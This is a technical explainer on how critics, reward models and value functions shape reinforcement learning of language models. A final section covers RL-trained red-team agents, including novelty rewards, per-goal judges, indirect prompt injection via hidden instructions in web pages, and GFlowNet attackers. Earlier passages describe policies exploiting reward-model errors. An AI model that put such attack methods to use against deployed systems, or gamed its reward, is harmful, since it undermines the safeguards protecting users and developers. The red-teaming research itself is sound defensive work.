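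One network can nevertheless serve as both reward model and value function. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) observed that developers train a reward model only on its output at the last token and ignore its earlier outputs. An ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better of two complete answers 92.6% of the time. Given only the first half of each answer, it was right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance.

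Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss, one that pulls each token's score toward the final score and one that pulls it toward the next token's score. Both follow the form of standard methods for training a value function. Accuracy on half answers rose to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at 92.5%. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the running score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as later numbers were correct.

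Using this one frozen network as both reward model and value function cut PPO's peak memory by 27% and its time per step by 19%, and the resulting policy scored similarly. The two roles remain distinct because training raises the network's output at the last token and uses its outputs at earlier tokens only as predictions. The frozen network predicts outcomes for continuations like those in its training data, and the policy moves away from that data as it learns, but this did little harm in Nikulkov's experiments.

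The confusion between reward and value can also affect the reward model itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that when people compare single steps taken from the same situation, and judge each step by the reward they expect to follow from it, the differences between the learned rewards equal the differences in value. Suppose a labeler prefers picking up a key because it opens a door worth opening. The reward model learns to reward having the key, and a policy trained on it can earn reward by collecting keys even if it never reaches the door.

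### Marks inside an output

Some critics reward parts of an output as well as the whole. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a frozen language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, to point out the good and bad phrases in each output. The aim was to give the policy more to learn from than a single score at the end.

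In one worked example, the policy is supposed to write positive movie reviews and produces "The movie boasts breathtaking visuals, but the story falls flat." A sentiment classifier gives the whole sentence −2. A language model lists "breathtaking visuals" as positive and "story falls flat" as negative, and a program gives each word in the positive phrase +1 and each word in the negative phrase −1. The researchers weighted these word scores by 0.2 for this task, so the first phrase adds 0.4 to the reward and the second subtracts 0.6. The classifier's −2 is added at the last token, which brings the total reward to −2.2.

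GPT-3.5's marks are part of the reward, unlike the output of a value function, which also provides a number at every token. If the classifier scores two sentences the same, the one with more phrases that GPT-3.5 considers positive gets a higher reward. GPT-3.5 is therefore a critic, and its mistakes become part of what the policy is trained to maximize.

The extra marks helped GPT-2 Large learn to avoid toxic text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 2.6% with the final score alone and 0.8% with the marks added. When Cao and colleagues marked the same proportion of words at random as a control, the benefit disappeared, so the improvement must have come from where the language model placed the marks. These were small models writing short texts, with at most 20 tokens per continuation in the main toxicity test. The researchers also expected that evaluating the policy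 would become harder for a frozen critic as the policy improved.

### Value functions that reason in text

The 2026 system that Shan and colleagues call a "generative critic" is a value function. An ordinary value function outputs its prediction in a single pass, without writing anything. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary value functions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter model would solve mathematics problems from a given point. The larger ones were hardly more accurate than the smaller, and the results varied a lot with the random starting conditions. The researchers suspected that the task takes more computation steps than a single pass allows.

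One version of the value function writes out its reasoning, then scores the policy's chance of success from 0 to 10, and the score is then divided by ten. Its errors were smaller than the ordinary value function's at every model size, and they shrank as the model grew. It correctly picked the most promising of eight possible next passages 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary value function and 12.5% for guessing.

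Since this value function is itself a language model that writes text, the researchers could train it by reinforcement learning too. If it predicts $\hat v$ and the policy goes on to earn $r$, its own reward is

$$R = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

A prediction of 0.6 scores 0.84 if the policy then solves the problem and 0.64 if it fails. The scoring formula is a critic by the definition used here, because training raises the score. The model trained on that score is still only a value function for the policy that solves the problems.

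A test with GPT-5 shows how predicting a value differs from judging an answer. Prompted without special training to predict the smaller model's chances of solving a problem, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.164. The error fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and recent average reward and asked GPT-5 to infer the model's abilities from its partial solution. An 8-billion-parameter value function trained for the task reached 0.051 with the same prompt. Shan and colleagues contrast GPT-5's results with the success of prompted language models as judges. Predicting whether a model will solve a problem requires knowing how capable that model is, which a judge doesn't need to know to assess an answer.

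The final policy did modestly better than the alternatives, averaging 51.9% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary value function and 50.2% for one trained with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, and each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

### Critiques without a score

A critique can shape training without including a numerical score. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents for multi-step tasks, such as customer service and the game 20 Questions. They used a single language model for every role, with a different prompt for each.

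1. As the policy, it proposes an action.
2. It predicts in words what is likely to happen if the agent takes that action, then writes whether the action was the best choice and why.
3. It revises the action in light of this critique.
4. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the revised action at the first attempt.

In one game, the hidden object was a raisin. The agent had established that it was a fruit, not red, and common in salads, and was about to ask whether it was green. The critique was that asking about colors one by one ignored taste and size. The revised question was whether the object was common in fruit salad.

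In the last step of this procedure, the policy learns to imitate its own improved action. The update uses no policy gradient and no score for the critique, so the model that writes the critique is not a critic in the sense used here, despite the name of the method. It is most like a value function, since it predicts how the current policy will perform. The proof that the method reaches the best policy does assume that critiques can be ranked from worst to best, and the researchers suggest ranking them by how positive they are. That would amount to a score, but the training procedure never calculates it.

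Text worked well as a training signal. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent succeeded in 42% of simulated retail customer-service cases, compared with 28% for PPO and 24% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59%, 47% and 48%. On mathematics problems, which the agent answers in a single step, it beat PPO by only 1.3 percentage points with the larger model. When Hong and colleagues replaced the text with numerical values, the smaller model succeeded in only 18% of the retail cases. However, that version had to estimate a value for every token, which the researchers consider hard to do precisely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text.

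### A model that scores its own output

Pan and colleagues treat self-reward, in which a model supplies its own reward, as a separate category from learned models and fixed rules. A model that does this still counts as a critic, because the definition doesn't require the critic and the policy to be different models. In practice, it matters whether the copy of the model that does the scoring changes during training.

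Cao and colleagues tried one version with Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, as both policy and critic. They trained the policy and kept the critic frozen. An outside toxicity detector still provided the final score, so the model was not the only evaluator of its own output. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 3.7%, compared with 12.5% when the policy was trained on the final score alone.

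If the policy and the critic share parameters and both change during training, the reward no longer has a fixed meaning. A rising score could mean that the outputs are improving or that the critic is becoming more lenient. Using a frozen copy as the critic solves this problem but not self-preference, a language model's tendency to favor its own text, which Pan and colleagues list among the known biases of rewards from AI feedback.

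### What a language model adds to a classifier, and what it costs

The main advantage of a judge is that developers can change its instructions without retraining it or collecting new labels. People can also read a judge's reasons. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, the predicted chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. The accompanying text identifies the mistake, while the number alone would have shown only that something had gone wrong. The reasons still need checking, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that language models' written reasoning contains inconsistencies and factual errors.

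This flexibility requires more computation. A reward model reads a finished output in one pass, which Besta and colleagues say takes considerably less computation than generating text. A judge that gives explanations has to generate one token by token for every output the policy writes. The extra computation can be worthwhile. Cao and colleagues found that their method with Llama 2 outperformed ordinary PPO even when both used the same amount of computation.

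Judges can also change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. When Nikulkov had a language model compare the outputs of two trained policies, 22.8% of the verdicts depended on which answer came first. The policies were about equally good, so many of these were probably close calls, but close calls are common in reinforcement learning, where the critic often compares several attempts by one policy at the same prompt. Pan and colleagues note a related weakness in trained reward models, whose scores can shift considerably when an answer's wording changes slightly. A policy under training can learn to exploit either weakness.

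Although judges are more versatile than reward models, Lambert reports that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks, even when trained specifically for judging. When the standard is fixed and many comparisons are available, a reward model is cheaper and, on this evidence, the better critic. A judge is more useful when the standard keeps changing or nobody has collected the labels.

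## Does a critic turn an imitating model into a reinforcement learner?

A critic can score whatever a policy writes, while imitation only uses text that already exists. It is tempting to conclude that adding a critic makes an imitating model into a reinforcement learner, which can then do better than the people it copied. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. A language model is already a policy, because it gives every possible output a probability.
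2. A critic can score any output, including one that nobody has written before.
3. Training that raises the expected score of the policy's outputs is reinforcement learning.
4. Judging an output is easier than producing a good one, so the scores carry guidance that the policy lacks.
5. The scores stay valid on the outputs that training moves the policy toward.

If all five hold, the model can surpass its examples. For example, labelers preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to the human-written ones.

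The first premise is true of every language model that samples its text. The second is almost as certain, although a program that checks answers against an answer key can score only prompts that have one. The fifth is less certain because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a reward model has to extrapolate once the policy moves away from familiar text, and policies learn to exploit its errors. The other two premises, on what counts as reinforcement learning and whether judging is easier, are more open to dispute.

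### The best policy for a given critic

Under the KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, and the derivation shows what a critic can and cannot do. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability of output $y$, and $\rho(y)$ the starting model's. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

With its normalizing constant $Z$ written out, the reweighted model is

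$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y)/\rho(y)\right) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\rho$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{opt}})$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best policy. A real network may be unable to represent it exactly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the best policy the network can represent is then the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

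Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the critic scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the second row of the table.

| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | Average score |
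|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| Keep outputs that score at least 1 and imitate them | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Imitate outputs in proportion to their score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

If the starting model's probabilities match those of the human examples, a perfect imitator averages 0.40 however long it trains. With the critic's scores, the model can average much higher, but only by choosing good outputs more often. No policy in the table writes anything better than C, which the starting model already wrote one time in ten.

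An output that starts with zero probability would stay at zero under any reward. Language models give almost every text a probability above zero, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. Nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible text. Training instead estimates its direction from the outputs it samples, so an excellent output that never comes up earns no reward.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning

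The method in the fourth row of the table uses only imitation, yet its average score is higher than that of the optimum at $\beta = 1$. The developers sample outputs, discard the poor ones and fine-tune the model on the rest, much as Perez and colleagues did with their supervised attacker. If this counts as reinforcement learning, the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning is less clear than the third premise suggests.

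Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does count, in a loose sense. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if an output passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The policy's expected reward can be written in terms of outputs from the starting model, each weighted by how much more or less probable the policy has made it:

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) = \sum_y \rho(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\, R(y)$$

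Any positive number $x$ satisfies $x \geq 1 + \log x$. Applying this to the ratio $\pi(y)/\rho(y)$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \;\geq\; \sum_y \rho(y) R(y) \log \pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

The sum on the right is the ordinary imitation objective on the outputs that passed, so imitating them raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The bound gets looser as the policy moves away from the starting model. In the three-output example, B and C pass the filter, so the starting model's expected reward and the bound are both 0.3. After the policy has learned to imitate B and C, its expected reward is 1 but the bound is only 0.66. Raising the bound is the same as raising the reward near the starting model, but further away the two objectives can favor different policies.

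Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds, so the best policy is always to pull right. Suppose the starting policy pulls each lever equally often. One third of its successes come from the left lever and two thirds from the right, so a policy that imitates them will pull right 67% of the time. More training on the same successes won't change that. If the developers collect new attempts from the improved policy and again keep only the successes, the figure rises to 80%, and after another round to 89%. Repeated filtering approaches the best policy because each round uses attempts from the latest policy.

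The same improvement is possible without new attempts. Qin and Springenberg weight each old example by $q(y)/\rho(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the policy. In the lever example, once the policy pulls right 67% of the time, reweighting the original successes raises that to 80%. The weights can become extremely large on long texts because the ratios multiply across tokens. A ratio of 1.05 per token grows to more than $10^{21}$ over a thousand tokens, so the method has to cap or smooth the weights. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* examines a related scheme that weights individual tokens, and finds that it too has a tighter bound than standard fine-tuning but is unstable on some tasks.

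A model trained only on filtered outputs also learns nothing from failures. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, show that the update from filtered outputs is a special case of a reinforcement-learning-style update, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. An output with a reward of 0 then contributes nothing, whereas a baseline would give it a negative advantage. In their experiments, filtering did worse than methods with a baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training without negative examples pushes the policy to stay close to the model that generated the data, which limits progress until developers sample again. In *Agent Q* (2024), fine-tuning on filtered outputs also tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

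Qin and Springenberg are right that there is no sharp boundary between imitation and reinforcement learning. A single update on filtered outputs from the current policy is a policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1. However, their argument also covers examples that people wrote and a curator selected, since the "starting model" in the derivation can be a person. Almost all supervised fine-tuning would then count as reinforcement learning, and the term would distinguish little. More useful distinctions are how often training scores the policy's latest outputs and whether it uses the failures.

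A model learns from its own outputs only if a critic scores some of them higher than others. SPIN, a 2024 method, treats human examples as preferred outputs and the model's own outputs as rejected ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that one version of SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as supervised fine-tuning. This version gives all the model's outputs the same score, so the updates from those outputs cancel out on average.

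### One reply as a single choice

Another objection is that most language-model training leaves out what makes reinforcement learning difficult. A chatbot that writes one reply and receives one score makes a single choice and never has to act again in a changed situation.

Writing a reply can be modeled as a sequence of actions or as a single choice. Pan and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A 500-token reply is then a sequence of 500 actions, but each action has only one possible result, the addition of that token to the text. If the only reward comes at the end, the expected total reward over all 500 actions equals the expected score of the whole reply, so the training objective is the same as for a single choice among all possible replies.

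This removes one of the usual reasons for learning by trial and error. In robotics, a policy that practices can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues note that this argument doesn't obviously apply to a language model that cannot delete what it has written. Models that write out their reasoning are a partial exception, since they can notice and correct an error in it before giving the final answer.

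Training a model on scored replies is still reinforcement learning, which has long included single-choice problems, called contextual bandits. The 2022 red-team agent is an example, since it earned each reward with a single question. A model trained this way learns which texts score well but gets no practice at pursuing a goal through a changing situation.

An imitating model needs an environment as well as a critic to become a reinforcement learner. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer, where each action changes what the agent will face next. The researchers first fine-tuned it in several rounds on action sequences that had passed a check. Each round restarted from the same base model with a larger dataset, to keep the agent from drifting. They then used reinforcement learning in working computer environments, where a program for each task checked the result. They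 did this to get past the plateau fine-tuning had reached and to improve decisions over long tasks. Both stages relied on automatic checks of the agent's work, so a critic alone did not distinguish the second stage from the first.

### Why a learned reward can help

A reward model seems to add nothing new to a policy's training, because developers could have trained the policy directly on the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

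Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does exactly this. It uses the earlier equation $r(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y)/\rho(y)\right) + \beta \log Z$, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it. The formula for human preferences uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$ cancels and the policy itself can take the place of the reward model:

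$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\rho(y_1)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\rho(y_2)}\right)$$

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, DPO gives the same policy as training a reward model and then doing reinforcement learning. The conditions are that training finds the exact optimum and that the policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards. Using a separate reward model and reinforcement learning cannot add information about what people prefer, because the reward model contains at most the information in the comparisons, and the outputs sampled later come with no new human judgments.

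In practice, the longer route through a reward model worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize text. They gave the reward model the same starting point and the same human comparisons as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. Both routes used DPO, so only the data differed. GPT-4o, as judge, consistently favored the policies trained on their own ranked summaries. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved further when it was trained on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model that had learned from the same comparisons.

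The researchers tested several explanations that didn't hold up:

- **More training.** A second pass over the original comparisons took as many steps as the extra round with the reward model, but gave a worse result.
- **More samples.** Ranking summaries for nearly three times as many prompts barely helped.
- **More varied comparisons.** The extra round still improved the policy when all the summaries in the comparisons came from a single model.

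Their own explanation is that a reward model has an easier job. It only needs to recognize a good summary once it is finished. A policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in view. In the version of the problem without a starting model, the ideal policy's score for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum runs over every complete output that begins this way, so the score for a single token depends on the rewards of an enormous number of texts. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze. Recognizing a successful route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every point in the maze. DPO tries to learn all the turns from the comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning works them out from a simpler rule about which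 routes succeed.

This changes what the fourth premise can mean. The guidance in a learned reward was already in the comparisons, and the policy lacked it only because direct training had failed to extract it. Unit tests and answer keys, by contrast, can contain information that was never in the policy's training data.

### Measuring the gap between judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They had reward models pick the best of several summaries from the same policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. If recognizing a good summary took as much capacity as writing one, the small reward model should have done noticeably worse.

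They also tried to remove the gap to see whether the longer route would lose its advantage. One way was to simplify the writing by limiting summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. Training on ranked outputs then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

The other way was to make the judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference. To predict this score, a reward model would need to have learned the reference summary for each text, and a model that had learned the references could write them out. Training on ranked outputs gave no improvement here. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

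These results fit the explanation well, but they come from one kind of task and fairly indirect measurements. Two-word summaries differ from normal ones in other ways, and they may leave less room for improvement. GPT-4o generated the training pairs for that test, ranked them and judged the results. Swamy and colleagues present the explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

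In some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A dedicated solver can spend an hour on a sudoku that takes a minute to check. The gap is small for a question like the year of a little-known treaty, because a model that could reliably recognize the right year would already know the answer. A critic with the same knowledge as the policy adds little in that case, unless it can look up the treaty. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the critic has access to as well as on the task. For example, a program with an answer key can mark a mathematics problem instantly, but somebody had to solve the problem first.

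### New abilities or more frequent old ones

Even if a critic reliably raises the average score, the model may only be doing more often what it could already do. Researchers disagreed about this in 2025 and 2026, mostly over models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code.

The optimistic view draws on Atari games and Go, where programs trained by reinforcement learning found strategies for themselves and some surpassed the best human players. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a widespread belief that language models would do the same. Supporters pointed to reports such as the one on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and to habits such as checking and refining an answer, which they attributed to the training.

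Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. Suppose a starting model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the starting model 6%. With 128 attempts, the starting model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

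The real results followed the same pattern. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions other groups had trained by GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems on every benchmark, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version. One trained model led by nearly 30% at first, but its starting model also overtook it eventually. Tests on programming and on problems with images led to the same conclusion.

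Lucky guesses, in which a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, don't seem to account for the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after the researchers left out one unclear case for the starting model. These samples are small, but guessing is even less plausible for code, which has to pass all its tests.

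The theory predicts only part of this result. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. It should therefore succeed at least as often as the starting model on every training problem, with any number of attempts. Since the trained models solve a narrower range of problems than the starting models, the loss must come from how real training departs from the ideal. One likely cause is that rare successes seldom appear in the samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail in 92% of cases, and the group then gives GRPO no learning signal. Updates on other problems still change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. The red-team agents that collapsed onto a single topic had also raised their success rate by becoming less varied.

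Distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve. This is consistent with the reweighting formula, because the stronger model contributes solutions that the weaker one would almost never sample.

Training could still produce new abilities in principle. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right a tenth of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution once in ten billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the whole solution about 35% of the time. The model could already do each step, but the complete solution is new in practice. Yue and colleagues' tests included competition problems harder than much of the training material, where such combinations might have shown up,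 but the starting models still caught up with the trained ones. The researchers think that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result.

Song and colleagues changed the feedback instead. They argue that one score per attempt teaches a model very little when it cannot yet solve the task. In their method, a judge explains what is wrong with an attempt, and the model tries again with the explanation in its prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to give the improved answer when it sees only the original prompt, so it can learn from answers it would rarely have found unaided. This method did better than GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

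That result shows that the limit on learning from a score alone need not apply to richer feedback, but a higher score on a single attempt doesn't establish that the model has a new ability. The judge may also pass its own knowledge to the model, which would make the method partly distillation. Yue and colleagues tested the disputed question of whether training adds new abilities more directly, and their evidence suggests that the training methods of early 2025 mostly made existing solutions more frequent. It is weaker evidence about models trained for much longer or in richer environments.

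Producing correct answers more often can still matter a great deal, because one correct answer among 128 is useful only to somebody who can tell which it is. Unit tests make this easy, and the starting model may then be the better choice. A person who asks a question once and cannot check the answer is much better off with the trained model.

### What "turning into" can mean

Strictly speaking, the reinforcement learner is the whole training system, including the critic and the update rule. Adding a critic doesn't change the model's basic operation. The model doesn't normally receive the reward as input; the training program uses it only to adjust the model's parameters. After training, the model is a fixed policy shaped by reinforcement learning.

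In that sense, the claim is correct for any language model and any critic that scores some of the model's outputs higher than others. But it is little help in predicting how good the model will become. If the critic were a random number generator, the training would still be reinforcement learning, but the model would have nothing useful to learn.

A model can write better answers on average than the people it imitated if two conditions hold. First, judging answers must be easier than producing them, as it seems to be for summaries, or the critic must have information that the policy lacks, such as a set of tests. Second, the critic's scores must remain valid as the policy changes, which depends on the critic and on how strongly training optimizes against it. To become an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, the model also needs an environment where its actions have consequences.

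## Varied attacks and a target that learns

In the 2022 experiment, the most successful agent asked about invisibility in most of its questions, and the target was no safer at the end than at the start. Later researchers rewarded agents for variety as well as success. To make the target safer, they trained it on the same scores with the sign reversed.

### Why a single attack wins

Suppose an agent has three attacks that succeed 60%, 55% and 50% of the time. It succeeds 55% of the time if it uses them equally often, and 60% if it always uses the first. The expected reward is a weighted average of the three rates, so no mixture can beat the best single attack. A developer who wants to fix the target would rather know about all three, but the agent gets no extra reward for using different attacks.

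The agent also starts to repeat itself when several attacks are equally good. It happens to find one of them early, and the update makes that attack more frequent. The agent then samples the others less often, so they have fewer chances to earn a reward.

A stronger KL penalty can make the attacks more varied, but *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* points out that it also keeps the agent close to its starting model, which may be bad at red teaming.

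### Rewards for novelty

The 2024 method adds three terms to the objective. If $x$ is the attack and $r(y)$ is the classifier's score for the target's reply, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_1(x) + \lambda_2 B_2(x)\right]$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus. It gives more reward to attacks that the agent rarely writes, which makes the agent's output more random. $B_1$ and $B_2$ measure an attack's novelty. $B_1$ is the negative of its overlap in wording with earlier attacks (Self-BLEU), and $B_2$ is the negative of its similarity in meaning to them. A separate model estimates this similarity by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists.

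Suppose a familiar attack scores 0.9 for success and −0.8 for novelty, while a new one scores 0.6 and −0.1. With a novelty weight of 0.5, the total reward is 0.5 for the familiar attack and 0.55 for the new one. The novelty score compares an attack with everything the agent has written during training, so the reward for an attack falls as the agent repeats it.

In the first test, a small GPT-2 model added a few words to truncated movie reviews so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text. The agent with the novelty terms succeeded about as often as agents without them, and its attacks were more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than the other methods, apparently because it searched more widely.

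However, the researchers measured variety by wording and embeddings, the same two kinds of similarity they had used in the reward. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) later tested an agent of this type in *Active Attacks* and found that its attacks could have very different embeddings and still fall into only a few categories of harm.

### A goal and a reward for each attack

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave each attack its own goal instead of scoring every attack with the same classifier. They had a language model write a long list of goals, each with a criterion for success, and turn records of earlier attacks by people into goals and criteria.

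The agent receives a goal in its prompt and writes an attack. A judge then reads the target's reply and answers a yes-or-no question about the criterion, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". For goals involving unsafe content, half the reward comes from the judge and half from a general moderation classifier. An agent that always wrote the same attack would fail at most of its goals.

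Separate goals made the subjects of the attacks more varied, but the agent still tended to learn a few tactics and apply them to every goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts, each with the earlier ones in its prompt, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing from those before it. They measured difference mainly by style and tactics, since the goal already determines the subject.

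The method also made it possible to train agents for indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other outside text divert a model from its user's request. Because the hidden instructions could call for almost anything, no single classifier can detect every successful attack. Beutel and colleagues reported that the attacks on both tasks were effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

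### Sampling in proportion to reward

A third approach changes what training aims for. As Yun and colleagues describe it, Lee and colleagues trained an agent in 2025 to write each attack with a probability proportional to

$$R(x) = \rho(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

where $s(x)$ is the average probability, according to the classifier, that the target's reply is harmful. Suppose two attacks are equally common in the starting model and score 0.9 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first should be about 2.7 times as frequent as the second, so the agent should still write the second 27% of the time when choosing between them.

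This is the same distribution as the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The difference lies in how training approaches it. Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which minimizes

$$\left(\log \pi(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

where training also learns the constant $Z$. The loss is zero for every attack only when the agent's probabilities match $R(x)/Z$. It can be calculated for any text, including attacks that the agent wrote long ago, so the training program can store rare successes and reuse them. PPO learns from recent samples and loses sight of an attack once the agent stops writing it.

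Storing attacks preserves only those the agent has already found. Yun and colleagues saw GFlowNet agents settle on the easiest kinds of failure. In one set of examples, every attack was a reworded request for the same sort of private information.

To make the old attacks stop working, the researchers periodically fine-tuned the target to refuse the attacks collected so far, returned the agent to its starting parameters and emptied its store. The agent then had to find other weaknesses to earn a reward. The variety of attacks increased for about five rounds, then leveled off. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

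To compare methods, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small targets to refuse 1,024 attacks from each method, then tested them on attacks from all the methods. Targets trained on the new method's attacks withstood 99.7% of the test attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for those trained on attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet, 82.9% for those trained on attacks from PPO with a novelty reward, and 39.6% for targets without fine-tuning. The new method's attacks succeeded 31% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new method's attacks.

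As in 2022, the same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes. The targets also learned from examples of refusals. Yun and colleagues checked that one target still did well on six general tests, including school mathematics and multiple-choice science, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### What variety costs

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft measured the trade-off between attack success and variety. They used GRPO to train three 14-billion-parameter agents against GPT-4.1. The agents differed only in how training controlled the entropy of their output: one had no control, one received an entropy bonus, and the third used a method that rescales the updates to keep entropy steady. Each agent then wrote eight attacks for every test goal. They measured variety with self-BLEU, which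 runs from 0 to 1 here, with lower values meaning more varied wording.

| | Successful attacks | Self-BLEU | Distance between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Steady entropy | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus modestly increased variety but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that most of the added variety was in the wording, and all three agents still relied on a narrow set of strategies. Raising the bonus further made the agent's text incoherent.

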